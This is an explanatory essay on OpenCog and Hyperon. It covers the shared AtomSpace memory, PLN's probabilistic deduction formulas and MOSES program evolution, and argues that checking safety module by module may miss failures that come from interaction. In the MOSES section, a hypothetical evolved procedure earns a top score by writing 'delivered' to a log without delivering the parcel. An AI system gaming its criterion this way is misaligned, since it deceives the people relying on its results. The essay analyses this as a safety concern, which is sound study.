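# Cognitive synergy in OpenCog and the limits of checking its safety module by module

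## OpenCog, its shared memory and the question of checking it part by part

OpenCog is an open-source software project that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to pursue many kinds of goals in many kinds of surroundings. Its principal designer is the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. OpenCog combines several different programs, whereas many of today's best-known AI systems rely on one large neural network trained on a great deal of data. One reasons with probabilities, another evolves small programs, and another allocates processing time. All of OpenCog's programs read and write a shared memory called the AtomSpace. The project's papers call each of these programs a "cognitive process", for which a plainer word is "module".

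OpenCog's designers expect intelligence to come largely from modules helping one another. They call this cognitive synergy, which *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) defines as processes helping each other past bottlenecks in their own work. Engineers usually assess the safety of a complicated machine by checking each part against its specification and then reasoning from the parts to the whole. That method is open to doubt when the behaviour that matters most comes from the parts acting on each other.

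### From Webmind to Hyperon

*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces the project back to Webmind, an attempt in the late 1990s to run large numbers of pattern-recognising agents across the internet. The networks and computers of the time could not support it. Goertzel and a team that included Cassio Pennachin, Andre Senna and Pei Wang then built the Novamente Cognition Engine, which kept much of Webmind's philosophy but reorganised the software. Webmind's main loop went from agent to agent, each carrying out its own functions, while Novamente's went from one cognitive process to the next, all working on the same central store of nodes and links. Goertzel thinks Webmind's design would have suited a machine with many thousands of independent processors, but Novamente's had a better chance of running efficiently on ordinary computers, which keep memory and processor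 apart. Hardware was therefore much of the reason for the shared memory that is central to the safety question.

In January 2008 the team released large parts of Novamente as open source under the name OpenCog, and outside contributors began to add to it. Linas Vepstas wrote a pattern matcher that grew into something close to a programming language. OpenCog is a framework that supplies the memory and the tools. CogPrime, later renamed PrimeAGI, is the design for a mind to run on that framework, and it specifies which modules the mind has and how they serve its goals. According to *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, as of 2017 each CogPrime module was implemented in its own style, partly for historical reasons. Some pieces of the modules existed as nodes and links in the shared memory and others ran as external programs, though the designers intended to move all the core processes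 into that memory.

By about 2020 OpenCog had become too slow and too hard to use for what its developers wanted. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov had connected it to Torch, a library for neural networks, and found that OpenCog lagged far behind the networks it was supposed to work with. The developers decided to rebuild it almost from scratch as Hyperon, and the old system is now called "OpenCog Classic". Hyperon's main novelty is MeTTa, a programming language whose programs are stored in the AtomSpace alongside the knowledge and can rewrite both programs and knowledge.

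### The project in 2026

Hyperon is usable but unfinished. In November 2025 the ASI Alliance, formed by SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and CUDOS, announced a first alpha release at the Web Summit in Lisbon. Goertzel, who heads the alliance, said there that the AtomSpace and MeTTa now existed in fast, scalable versions but that the framework still needed work. At about the same time he released a whitepaper on Hyperon and PRIMUS, the current design for a mind on the new platform. PRIMUS still includes probabilistic logic, program evolution and the attention system. *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025), a news item reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, summarises the whitepaper's design. Goals, facts, procedures and neural patterns all go into the AtomSpace, and two control loops work on this shared memory, one pursuing goals and the other looking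 for patterns in the background. This coupling is deliberate, and *ActPC-Chem* (2024), a technical paper from the project, describes PRIMUS as a "tightly-coupled hybrid cognitive architecture".

The tools have improved faster than the AGI they are meant to support. TrueAGI's *PeTTa v1.0*, published in March 2026, translates MeTTa programs into Prolog, an older logic programming language, and its developers described it as ready for production use. Its main developer, Hammer, reported in *MeTTa language transpiler* an average speedup of 500 times or more over the project's reference interpreter, which lacks most optimisations. The best-known application is OmegaClaw, a software agent with long-term memory. Its control loop is about 200 lines of MeTTa, according to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide from Fetch.ai. An ordinary large language model handles the conversation,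 and Hyperon adds a thin layer of symbolic memory and reasoning. Goertzel, in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, is enthusiastic about the agent but says it is not human-level AGI and still lacks sophisticated control of inference and the creation of new concepts. In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (2026), he gave 2027 or 2028 as his best guess for human-level AGI from any source.

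The project is tiny compared with the leading AI laboratories. TrueAGI's *Releases*, the change log of the reference interpreter, lists eleven contributors across versions 0.2.1 to 0.2.10, two of whom made most of the changes. Other people work on PeTTa and on the large-scale versions of the AtomSpace, so the total is higher. Goertzel, in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, mentions computing commitments of around a hundred billion dollars at the big laboratories. He also appeals there for executives, researchers and investors to join him, because the organisation that would deploy Hyperon at scale does not yet exist. The question of whether OpenCog is safe is therefore mostly about a design that has been only partly implemented.

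### Atoms and the AtomSpace

Everything in the AtomSpace is an Atom, which is either a node or a link. A node stands for a thing or an idea, and a link joins Atoms, including other links. Goertzel and colleagues call this a metagraph, a richer structure than a graph, which is an ordinary network of points and lines. Each Atom can also carry numerical values and a type, which fixes what sort of thing it is.

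Take a delivery robot that needs to know about winter roads. Its memory holds three nodes: `rain`, `frost` and `icy-road`. A link of type `And` joins the two premises, rain and frost. A link of type `Implies` then joins that `And` link to the conclusion. In MeTTa's notation the whole statement reads:

`(Implies (And rain frost) icy-road)`

The `Implies` link carries a truth value made up of two numbers, strength and confidence. Strength is the estimated probability that the statement holds, say 0.9, and confidence reflects how much evidence supports that estimate, say 0.6. With these values, the robot estimates that rain and frost together produce an icy road about nine times in ten, based on a moderate amount of evidence. Other values record how much attention the Atom should currently get. In OpenCog Classic, each Atom is unique and never changes, but its values change all the time. Every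 module that looks up `frost` therefore gets the same node, with whatever values the last module left on it.

Modules find Atoms by describing their shape. A query is an expression with gaps in it, which MeTTa marks with a dollar sign:

`(match &self (Implies (And $x $y) icy-road) (Watch-for $x $y))`

`&self` refers to the AtomSpace that contains the program. The next expression is the pattern to search for, and the last is the form of the answer. The matcher searches for any link in which two premises together imply an icy road, finds the stored one, sets `$x` to rain and `$y` to frost, and returns `(Watch-for rain frost)`. A variable that appears twice must have the same value both times, so a search for `(Implies (And $x $x) icy-road)` finds nothing here.

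Stored Atoms can also contain variables. If the memory holds `(Same $a $a)`, meaning that anything is the same as itself, the query `(Same rain $y)` succeeds and sets `$y` to `rain`, while `(Same rain frost)` fails. Potapov says no existing database query engine offered this two-way matching, which is one reason the team built its own store.

Such a query does not specify where the Atom came from. A reasoning module can use a pattern that a learning module wrote a second earlier, without any arrangement between the two. This makes cooperation easy, but it also means that one module's mistake, or a correction made at the wrong time, can affect another module.

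### The modules

The modules that matter most for the safety question are these, with short descriptions that draw partly on the Hyperon project's forum:

- PLN (Probabilistic Logic Networks) draws uncertain conclusions from uncertain statements, by deduction, by generalising from cases, and by reasoning back from effects to likely causes.
- MOSES (Meta-Optimizing Semantic Evolutionary Search) evolves small programs to meet a stated criterion.
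- ECAN (Economic Attention Networks) decides which Atoms get processing time and which ones the system forgets.
- The pattern miner searches the AtomSpace for structures that keep recurring.
- The goal system, OpenPsi in OpenCog Classic and MetaMo in Hyperon, manages the system's motives.

*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* describes OpenCog's different modules as all acting on the shared memory by turning the nodes and links they find into new ones or by changing the weights on existing ones. This makes the interaction between modules easy to describe in general terms, but it does not specify what a particular module will find when it next reads the memory.

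### When every part passes and the whole fails

In computer science, a safety property is a statement that a specified bad event never happens, for example "The lift never moves with its doors open." The term is narrower than "safe" in everyday speech, because someone has to define the bad event exactly and in advance. It is also strict, since a single journey with the doors open violates the property, however many other journeys go well.

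Compositional analysis means proving something about a whole system from separate proofs about its parts. It is attractive largely because it saves work. The main obstacle is interference, which occurs when one module changes something that another module's correctness depends on.

A joint bank account shows all three. Two people share an account with £100 in it, and the safety property is that the balance never falls below zero. Each cash machine checks the balance and pays out only if there is enough. Neither machine will ever overdraw the account when tested alone. But if both people ask for £80 at the same moment, both machines can read a balance of £100 and pay out, leaving the account £60 overdrawn. Both machines followed their rule, but the first payment made the other machine's check out of date, a case that testing each machine alone does not cover.

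Each of the two machines takes two steps, check and then pay or refuse, so their steps can fall in six possible orders. In two of them, one machine finishes before the other starts, and the account stays in credit. In the other four, both machines check before either pays, and the account is overdrawn. Listing the orders is easy for two machines, but five machines have 113,400 and ten have about 2.4 quadrillion, which is why engineers would much rather check the parts separately.

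The same thing could happen to the delivery robot. Suppose PLN reads the statement about icy roads and starts a long chain of reasoning about tonight's route. Before it finishes, a learning module receives new weather data and corrects the statement's truth value, or ECAN discards an Atom that PLN was about to use. Although each module has done its job properly, the resulting route may rest on a mixture of old and new information that no module ever held as a whole.

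If OpenCog's intelligence comes from the interaction of its modules, can anyone check its safety without analysing that interaction? Goertzel raises a related question in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, a post he wrote after the AGI-26 conference in San Francisco. He proposes to build towards AGI by adding one mechanism at a time and measuring the result, but he raises the objection that general intelligence may emerge only from the whole. Performance might leap when twenty mechanisms work together, but not with any nineteen of them.

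He answers that adding a worthwhile mechanism should still measurably improve results on some tests, even if it slightly worsens them on others. Testers can also compare different combinations of mechanisms to separate what each one contributes from what they do jointly. A full comparison takes eight versions of the system for three mechanisms and 1,048,576 for twenty.

As an argument about usefulness this seems right to me-too engineering: add a part, keep it if it helps.

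Measurement can show that a part helps on average, which is enough to make it worth having. A safety property is a stricter standard, because one bad run violates it. If a system with nineteen of its twenty mechanisms shows no sign of the leap in ability, it may also show no sign of a harmful behaviour that needs all twenty. Goertzel recognises some of this danger, since he would not accept a better average score as progress if it concealed catastrophic failures.

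The bank account example supports the claim that checking modules one at a time is not enough to show that the system is safe, but not the stronger claim that no check could show it. Anyone can find the fault by listing six orders of events, and the bank can remove it by locking the account from the moment a machine checks the balance until it has paid. Separate proofs about the machines then work again, because each can assume that the balance won't change between the check and the payment. Somebody still has to think about how the machines interact, but only about one narrow part of that interaction.

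To show that no check is possible for OpenCog, a critic would need more than an example of interference. The critic would have to argue that nothing like the lock can exist for a memory that every module rewrites, or that it would destroy the cooperation the designers built the system to achieve. MeTTa's ability to rewrite its own programs makes such an argument more plausible for Hyperon than for a bank. If module checks are merely insufficient, developers can do more analysis, though this takes more work, but if no check can work, they would have to limit what the system can do or decide not to run it.

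## Probabilistic logic: how PLN draws conclusions

PLN looks like the easiest of OpenCog's modules to check separately, because its rules are formulas that a person can work through by hand. Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues set out the method in their book *Probabilistic Logic Networks*. They wanted a logic that could handle generalisation and guesswork as well as strict deduction, and still produce an answer when there was little evidence.

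### Strength and confidence

PLN's truth values, as in the icy-road example, pair a strength with a confidence. A strength of 0.6 with a confidence of 1 is a probability of 0.6 known for certain. The same strength with a confidence of 0 carries no information. The usual formula for confidence is

`confidence = n / (n + k)`

where n is the number of pieces of evidence and k is a setting the developers choose. With k at 10, five observations give a confidence of 0.33, fifty give 0.83 and five hundred give 0.98.

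Suppose the delivery robot has carried out 50 routine actions and 45 were harmless. After ten more, the harmless share would be between 45 out of 60 (0.75), if all ten did harm, and 55 out of 60 (0.92), if none did. The width of that interval is 0.17, and subtracting it from 1 gives the formula's confidence of 0.83. Intervals of this kind come from the statistician Peter Walley. Goertzel and colleagues found that in a chain of reasoning they soon widen to cover everything from 0 to 1, so PLN's more elaborate truth values use a narrower interval and include the probability that the later estimate will fall inside it.

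PLN uses two numbers because beliefs have to change. Wang (2011) argues in *Formalization of Evidence* that a single number lacks the information needed to revise it. A strength of 0.9 based on ten cases should change noticeably with an eleventh, but the same strength based on ten thousand cases should hardly change with one more. Pei Wang, who worked on Novamente, also designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). PLN grew out of NARS, and PLN's designers still compare the two.

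### One step of deduction

Suppose the robot is considering whether to leave a parcel with a neighbour. Its memory holds 100 past actions, of which 60 were harmless. Fifty of the 100 were routine, and 45 of those were harmless. The robot estimates that leaving the parcel is 80% likely to count as routine, and it needs to work out how likely the action is to be harmless.

Two links in the AtomSpace hold the premises:

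`(Inheritance candidate routine)` with strength 0.8

`(Inheritance routine harmless)` with strength 0.9

An `Inheritance` link means that things of the first kind tend also to be things of the second. PLN's deduction rule matches two such links when one ends with the term that the other begins with. A search of the AtomSpace finds this pair, and the rule builds a new link, `(Inheritance candidate harmless)`. A separate formula calculates the new link's strength from the numbers on the old ones. PLN then writes the link and its truth value into the AtomSpace.

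With A for the candidate, B for routine and C for harmless, the formula is

`s_AC = s_AB × s_BC + (1 − s_AB) × r`

where r is the rate of C among the things that are not B:

`r = (s_C − s_B × s_BC) / (1 − s_B)`

Here `s_AB` is the probability that an A is a B, and `s_B` is the share of actions in memory that are B. The first product, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, covers the possibility that the candidate is routine. The rest covers the possibility that it isn't. Since 45 of the 60 harmless actions were routine, the other 15 were among the 50 non-routine ones, so 30% of non-routine actions were harmless. The formula for r gives the same result: (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.9)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.3. The candidate has a 20% chance of being non-routine, which adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the estimated chance that it is harmless is 0.78.

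The new link also needs a confidence. In the simplest approximation, PLN multiplies the confidences of the two premises, so 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.72. A more careful method draws many random values for the premises from the range their truth values allow and runs the formula on each. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the conclusion is.

PLN gets its other basic rules by combining deduction with Bayes' rule, which reverses a link. In the robot's memory, 90% of routine actions were harmless, and Bayes' rule gives the share of harmless actions that were routine as 0.9 × 0.5/0.6 = 0.75, or 45 out of 60. Induction, PLN's rule for generalising from shared cases, reverses one premise and then applies deduction. Abduction, its rule for guessing that two things belong together because they share a property, reverses the other premise instead. Any weakness in the deduction formula therefore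 carries over to both rules.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes independence, meaning that routine actions similar to the candidate are as likely to be harmless as other routine actions, and that the same is true of non-routine actions.

To see how much depends on this, suppose the 80% comes from five past actions that resemble the candidate, four of them routine. Memory also records 40 actions that did harm, five routine and 35 non-routine. All five actions resembling the candidate could be among those 40. The premises also allow all five to have been harmless, so the true rate of harmless actions among them could be anything from 0 to 1.

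The figure of 0.78 is the average over all these possibilities. Four actions picked at random from the routine ones would include 3.6 harmless ones on average, and one picked from the non-routine ones would add 0.3, for a total of 3.9 out of five, or 0.78. Goertzel and colleagues prove that, in general, the formula gives the mean if every arrangement that fits the premises is equally likely. However, that mean is taken over imaginary memories, and the robot has only one actual memory.

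The book acknowledges that real concepts violate the assumption in a predictable way. Members of a concept such as "cat" resemble one another, so two concepts that overlap tend to overlap more than chance would suggest, and the formula then gives too low a figure. If the size of the overlap is known, the system can use that value in the formula instead of the assumption. Otherwise it can use another formula, derived by treating concepts as compact shapes. The short form of this formula, `s_AB·s_BC / min(1, s_AB + s_BC)`, gives the robot 0.72 because it has no term for non-routine actions. A robot that required a probability of at least 0.75 before acting would act under the first formula but not under this one.

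### Merging evidence

PLN often reaches the same statement by more than one route, and other modules may add their own estimates. The revision rule merges these estimates. In its simplest form, it averages them, weighting each by its amount of evidence. If the 0.78 is based on 30 pieces of evidence and another module's estimate of 0.5 is based on 10, the merged strength is (30 × 0.78 + 10 × 0.5)/40 = 0.71.

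The total amount of evidence is harder to determine. It is 40 if the two estimates rest on separate observations, but only 30 if the larger set contains the smaller one. PLN's formula subtracts a fraction of the smaller count, and someone has to choose that fraction. Temple University's course notes on NARS, *Artificial General Intelligence*, limit revision to distinct bodies of evidence and give a separate rule for choosing between competing answers. PLN also has heuristics for cases where merging would be a mistake, such as keeping both estimates or averaging them without adding up the evidence.

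Counting the same evidence twice can seriously distort a system's conclusions. Goertzel and colleagues show this with a deliberately absurd example, in which a system starts out believing that between 70% and 90% of Americans are human. It combines this with a belief about how many humans are silly to draw a conclusion about silly Americans. Then it reasons backwards from that conclusion to a new estimate of how many Americans are human, and merges this with the old one. After one round the range falls to 58–71%, and further rounds bring it to about 43–56%, even though the system has learned nothing new.

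To prevent this, PLN can attach a "trail" to each Atom, listing the Atoms that influenced its truth value. If two trails overlap, the estimates are not independent. Complete trails would use too much memory, so the book suggests a limit of perhaps 10 or 20 entries. PLN can therefore miss longer chains of circular reasoning. The designers accept some circular reasoning as unavoidable in any mind with limited resources.

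### Choosing which inferences to make

The rules determine what PLN may conclude from given premises, but not which premises to combine or in what order. This problem is called inference control, and PLN approaches it with both backward and forward chaining. Backward chaining starts with a question, such as whether the candidate action is harmless, and looks for rules that could produce an answer. If a rule needs a premise that is missing or poorly supported, that premise becomes a further question. Forward chaining starts from what is already in memory and derives new statements, with a preference for surprising ones.

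Both run into a combinatorial explosion. With ten reasonable choices of rule and premises at each step, there are a thousand possible three-step chains and ten billion ten-step chains. An ordinary theorem prover can stop at the first proof it finds, since a proof settles the matter. PLN often has to keep searching, because one chain may give an answer with very little confidence and another may give a better one. It therefore has to decide how much more effort to spend on the question.

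The version in the book treats the choice between lines of reasoning as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited supply of coins between slot machines with unknown payouts. PLN scores each possible line by the evidence it has yielded for the effort spent. It then picks one at random, with a bias towards high scores, so it still occasionally tries unpromising lines. Goertzel and colleagues say these methods are adequate only for fairly simple inferences. For harder ones, PLN relies on other modules, including program evolution, pattern mining and the attention system, which steers it towards a small part of memory.

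Control affects both the speed and the correctness of PLN's conclusions. Suppose PLN is given that all penguins are birds and that 90% of birds fly. Deduction gives a 0.9 probability that a penguin flies, because the formula treats penguins as a random sample of birds. The book's remedy is to consult the narrowest category first, so PLN would use information about penguins before information about birds. If PLN makes the bad inference anyway, it can skip averaging a weakly supported 0.9 with a well-supported 0 during revision. Both remedies work only if the system already has relevant information about penguins and retrieves it in time.

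### Objections to PLN's foundations

The independence assumption is the most obvious part of PLN to criticise, and Goertzel himself calls it crude. In *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities* (2024), he replies that Bayesian networks, a standard tool for reasoning with probabilities, rely on similar or worse assumptions, and that NARS may contain hidden ones. This is a fair defence of PLN as a practical tool, but it doesn't help someone who wants a guarantee, because PLN still has the weakness even if other methods share it.

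Wang objects that PLN requires too much information before it can draw a conclusion. Its deduction formula needs the overall shares of B and C as well as the two links, and its induction and abduction formulas need overall shares too. NARS uses only the links. Goertzel answers that a reasoner without these shares cannot tell strong evidence from weak evidence. Suppose Ben is odd and has written a book on AGI. One stranger has also written a book on AGI, and another stranger is also odd. If there are 100 such authors and a million odd people, authorship is far better evidence than oddness that a stranger is Ben. PLN's abduction formula reflects this difference, whereas the NARS formula gives both guesses the same strength.

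Wang accepts that the clues differ. He replies that NARS can take the numbers into account once it has them and can reach a tentative conclusion in the meantime, while PLN must either have the numbers or assume them. Which approach is better depends on how often the system will have the overall shares. Those shares also depend on context. Goertzel notes that "cat" is a more probable term than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life but far less probable in cosmic physics. Likewise, if the robot's memory also held 100 records that were neither routine nor harmless, and PLN counted them, the estimate would drop from 0.78 to 0.74 although nothing about routine actions had changed.

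In a 2024 paper, Goertzel finds that PLN and NARS can give similar results when the overall shares are very uncertain. He compares their values for strength multiplied by confidence, using one worked example for each rule. For deduction, both systems give 0.302. For induction, PLN gives 0.302 and NARS gives 0.301, and for abduction, PLN gives 0.084 and NARS gives 0.118. The match for induction depends on setting the NARS parameter k to 0.5; with k at 1, NARS would give 0.20. Goertzel also says the systems diverge sharply when the overall shares are well known. The similarities he finds give little reason to think that either system's answers are right.

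PLN's designers justify applying probability theory to uncertain beliefs with a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which shows that any measure of plausibility meeting a few common-sense conditions must be probability on some scale. They admit that no reasoner with limited time and memory can fully meet those conditions. They think a system that comes close should end up with something close to probability, but they leave that argument for another paper. Goertzel's later *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation* (2020) instead derives PLN's simplest truth values, which are pairs of numbers, from a logic that tolerates contradictions. This supports the use of those pairs, but it doesn't cover the heuristic formulas PLN uses when information is missing, and most of the doubt is about those formulas.

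### What a check of PLN alone can establish

Without looking at any other module, a developer can prove that PLN's code computes the formulas correctly, that the formulas follow from their assumptions, and that no conclusion depends on itself within the length of a trail.

The developer can also make PLN reject impossible premises. Goertzel and colleagues' book gives an example in which the deduction formula magnifies an error in `s_AB` by a factor of 1.5. The example's premises are impossible because they make half of all things B and every B a C, but only a quarter of all things C. If `s_AB` were 0, the formula would return a probability of −0.5. With possible premises, an error in `s_AB` never grows, because the factor is the difference between two probabilities (0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for the robot). But a memory filled by several modules at different times could easily contain an impossible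 set of premises. The book supplies a consistency condition that catches such cases.

Even when the input probabilities are consistent with one another, a small error in one of them can change the conclusion substantially. If 95% of past actions were routine and the candidate action had an even chance of being routine, an error of 0.01 in the overall rate of harmlessness would shift the conclusion by 0.1. This is because the formula works out the rate for non-routine actions by subtraction, and these actions are so rare that a small error in the overall rate becomes a large error in theirs. A check of PLN can measure this sensitivity but cannot determine whether the overall rate is wrong.

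It also cannot show that the stored probabilities are right. The record of 45 harmless actions out of 50 may come from a log that left out complaints. The evidence may also be out of date, since PLN's revision rule assumes that other processes have already reduced the weight of old information, which the designers acknowledge the system cannot guarantee. Nor do trails show whether pieces of evidence are independent, because they record what happened inside the system, and two reports that enter it separately may both come from the same faulty sensor.

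The safety properties that a proof about PLN can guarantee therefore depend on how they are worded. A developer could prove that PLN never reports a probability of harmlessness above 0.75 unless the formula gives one, because that is a property of the module. This would not prove that the robot never does harm, which is a property of the robot in the world. Even if a 0.78 probability of harmlessness is perfectly accurate, 22 out of 100 such actions would do harm.

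PLN may also miss the most important premise. Suppose the AtomSpace also records that the neighbour's path is icy, and that only 40% of past actions on icy paths were harmless. If inference control never selects that link, PLN will still report 0.78, and a check of each step in its reasoning will find no error.

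## Evolutionary program learning: how MOSES writes programs

PLN applies formulas that people wrote, so a developer can check them before the system runs. MOSES writes new programs while the system is running, to meet whatever criterion it receives, so nobody has seen these programs beforehand. A program may be a rule for sorting data or a procedure for the robot to carry out.

MOSES builds on genetic programming, which keeps a population of programs, scores each one, discards the worst and makes new ones by altering and combining the rest. *A Representation of Programs for Learning and Reasoning* (Looks and Goertzel, 2008) describes two features of programs that make such a search wasteful. Programs with different texts often behave identically, so the search tests the same behaviour repeatedly. A small change to a program's text can also change its behaviour greatly, so a good program gives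 little guidance about where to find a better one.

Moshe Looks designed MOSES to deal with both problems. His doctoral thesis, *Competent Program Evolution* (2006), starts from optimisation methods that build a statistical model of which choices have worked so far. Those methods need a fixed list of settings to choose from, and programs rarely come with one. MOSES makes the list automatically, and a new one whenever the search moves to a different starting program.

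### One round of the search

Suppose the delivery robot has two rain sensors, `a` and `b`, and should report a fault when exactly one of them detects rain. The sensors have four possible combinations of readings. A program loses one point for each combination it gets wrong, so a perfect program scores 0 and all others score below 0. *Metalearning for Feature Selection* (2017) used this measure with MOSES.

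The search usually starts from something trivial. A program that always answers `true` is wrong twice and scores −2. Suppose MOSES has since found this one:

`not(and(not(a) or(not(b) not(b))))`

It first reduces the program. The repeated `not(b)` adds nothing, and denying that both sensors are off is the same as saying that at least one is on. The result is:

`or(a b)`

The program has shrunk from nine symbols to three and behaves as before. It scores −1 because it is wrong only when both sensors detect rain. Reduced Boolean programs have a standard shape, or normal form, in which layers of `and` alternate with layers of `or`, and `not` applies only to single inputs. Two programs that behave identically can still have different normal forms, but reduction removes many of the duplicates.

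MOSES now treats `or(a b)` as an exemplar, a program to build variations around. It adds adjustable points, known as knobs. With four of them, the template might be:

`and(or(K1 K2) or(K3 K4))`

K1 and K3 can each hold `a`, `not(a)` or nothing, and K2 and K4 can each hold `b`, `not(b)` or nothing. An empty `or` drops out. The exemplar has `a` in K1, `b` in K2 and nothing in K3 or K4. The 81 possible settings make up a deme, a subpopulation of programs grown from one exemplar.

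None of the eight possible single changes to the exemplar improves its score. For example, putting `not(a)` in K3 corrects the case where both sensors detect rain but spoils the case where only `a` does. Putting `not(b)` in K4 corrects the same case but spoils the one where only `b` detects rain. Only the two changes together give a perfect program, so a search that changed one knob at a time and kept only improvements would stop at the exemplar.

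MOSES gets past this by scoring a sample of settings and building a probabilistic model of which ones go with high scores. It then draws its next sample from the model. With K1 and K2 unchanged, the average score across the three settings of K4 is −1 for programs with `not(a)` in K3, −1.33 for those with nothing there, and −1.67 for those with `a`. `not(a)` therefore has the highest average, even though switching to it from the exemplar gains nothing. The model can also record which settings work well in combination. This matters more in larger demes, since 50 knobs with three settings each allow about 7 × 10²³ programs. However, Looks and Goertzel note that some modelling methods take time proportional to the cube of the number of knobs, so ten times as many knobs could take a thousand times as long.

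The best programs from the deme go back into a general pool. MOSES picks one of them as the next exemplar, builds a new deme around it and repeats the process until it finds a perfect program or runs out of time. According to *Info-Evo* (2021), each deme has its own exemplar and selection of inputs, but all demes share a success criterion.

### Results so far

MOSES solves the sensor task in practice. mevis' *Using MOSES to evolve programs*, a worked example for a tool that draws AtomSpaces, ran MOSES on the same four cases. It returned `and(or(not(a) not(b)) or(a b))`, in slightly different notation, with a score of 0.

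Most of the research evidence is old. By 2008, experiments had supported the use of normal forms for Boolean formulas and a few toy problems, such as steering a simulated ant along a trail of food. Looks and Goertzel then extended the normal forms to numbers, lists and actions, but had yet to test whether the extension made programs with similar text behave more alike. They also thought complex programs would need rearrangements that don't change behaviour but make later improvements possible. The number of possible rearrangements grows very quickly with program size, so they concluded that the system would have to learn which ones were promising, or get that knowledge from its designers.

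People have applied MOSES to clinical data, financial systems and the behaviour of virtual pet dogs, according to OpenCog's notes on the code. *A hybrid spatial data mining approach based on fuzzy topological relations* (2017), which applied MOSES to geographical data, says that the method usually outperforms standard genetic programming.

More recent systems use large language models to propose the changes. *MOSS* (2026), which is unrelated to MOSES, reviews several agents that edit their own source code. One of them, SICA, raised its score on a software-engineering benchmark in 2025. In another, Meta-Harness, the model that proposes changes can read records of earlier runs. This improves the results more than scores alone, which are all that the search in MOSES uses.

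The original MOSES code has seen little recent work. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed its last change as September 2023. iCog Labs has a project, *metta-moses*, to rewrite MOSES in MeTTa for Hyperon.

### Where the criterion comes from

In the sensor task, a person supplies a table of right answers. Inside OpenCog the criterion can come from the system itself. Goertzel, Looks and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Evolutionary Learning Overview*, describe it as a predicate stored in the AtomSpace, which takes a program and returns a number from 0 to 1. MOSES searches for the program that makes this predicate as true as possible. To find procedures that serve a goal, the system uses this predicate:

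`F(S) = PredictiveImplicationLink (ExOutLink S) G`

S is a procedure, `ExOutLink S` stands for running it, and G is the goal. The link's truth value measures how far running S goes with reaching G shortly afterwards. If the robot has rung the doorbell 50 times and a successful delivery followed 40 times, ringing the doorbell gets about 0.8. (Whether the robot then uses a procedure is a matter for the goal system.)

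A newly evolved procedure has no such record, and the robot cannot try thousands of candidates in the street, so another module has to estimate how well each would do. PLN can do this by reasoning from similar procedures, and Goertzel and colleagues also want it to give MOSES a memory of earlier problems. PLN has also generalised from patterns that MOSES found in gene data. PLN's estimates would affect which programs survive, and the progress of MOSES's search would help to decide how much reasoning PLN spends on each candidate.

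Other modules can also change what MOSES searches for or which inputs it can use. *Info-Evo* proposes dividing each deme into sub-demes that search under a "promise function" learned in the parent deme. A sub-deme would then optimise an estimate of which programs look promising instead of the original criterion. In *Metalearning for Feature Selection*, a separate process chose the inputs before MOSES ran, and MOSES's scores updated a database on which inputs had been useful. Preselecting inputs saves a great deal of searching, but if the process leaves out a sensor, no program MOSES writes can use it.

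### High scores for the wrong program

The mevis example also includes a harder task, a table of 32 rows with five inputs and an answer. MOSES returned a program with a score of −8, which suggests that it gets 24 rows right. The printed program makes exactly eight errors if the first column is the answer and the other five are the inputs. According to the example, the answer is in the last column, but the program gets that column wrong in 15 rows, no better than answering `true` every time.

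MOSES had almost certainly learned to predict the wrong column, so the program was useless for its stated purpose, even though the search had worked very well. Seven errors were unavoidable because seven combinations of those inputs appear twice with opposite answers. The program passed the four-row test, but that test could not reveal the mistake. In its table, each column is true when exactly one of the other two is true and false otherwise, so it makes no difference which column MOSES predicts.

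Two programs can also get the same score while making different kinds of errors. White (2020), in *Basic Question Moses Combo Program*, posted the output of a run in which the right answer was "true if any of three inputs is true". MOSES gave `or($1 $2 $3)` a score of 0, and gave both `true` and `or($1 $2)` a score of −1. Suppose the inputs are a robot's obstacle sensors and `true` means "stop". The program `true` keeps the robot standing still, while `or($1 $2)` lets it drive into anything that only the third sensor detects. The developer could penalise the second error more heavily, but only after recognising that it is worse.

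Goal-based criteria leave more room for this kind of failure. If G is true whenever the delivery log contains the word "delivered", a procedure that writes the word without delivering the parcel gets the maximum score. A procedure that the robot has used only on easy streets will also score well, whether or not it helps, because the link measures what tends to follow the procedure, which doesn't by itself show that the procedure caused it.

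Choosing programs by PLN's estimates also favors programs that were lucky in the cases PLN examined. Suppose MOSES considers 1,000 programs that each succeed half the time, and PLN judges each one from ten past cases. By chance, about eleven will show nine or ten successes, and MOSES will prefer those. Even if PLN's estimates are right on average, its estimates for the chosen programs will be too high. With k at 10, ten cases give a confidence of only 0.5, which should be a reason to treat the estimates with caution. But Goertzel and colleagues describe the criterion both as a single number and as a full truth value, and if MOSES ranks programs by strength alone, it ignores the low confidence.

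### Checking a program and checking the learner

A developer can check a small evolved program completely by running it on every combination of inputs. Five Boolean inputs have 32 combinations and thirty have about a billion, which a computer can still run through. Five hundred have 2⁵⁰⁰, which is far too many to test. Looks and Goertzel quote the computer scientist Leonid Levin's remark that "only math nerds" would call that number finite. Automatic solvers can often answer questions about large formulas without listing every case, though no known method is fast for all formulas.

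The program's type provides another check. In Looks and Goertzel's language, every expression has a type, such as Boolean, number, list or action result, and an action can never appear inside an expression of another type. A program of Boolean type can therefore read the robot's sensors but cannot move the robot. A developer can establish this safety property without knowing what the program is for.

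Resource use is harder to check. Looks and Goertzel propose building loops from `fold`, an operation that works through a list one item at a time and must stop when the list ends. This guarantees that the program finishes, but some programs built this way would run for longer than anyone could wait, so the system still needs a time limit. Programs that take actions are also hard to check, because the same action can have different results at different times and no table of inputs covers every possible result.

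Some proofs apply to the learner as a whole. A developer can prove that each reduction leaves a program's behaviour unchanged and that each variation produces a program of the right type. If `fold` is the only kind of loop available, every program will finish. These guarantees hold under any criterion because they follow from the language MOSES writes programs in.

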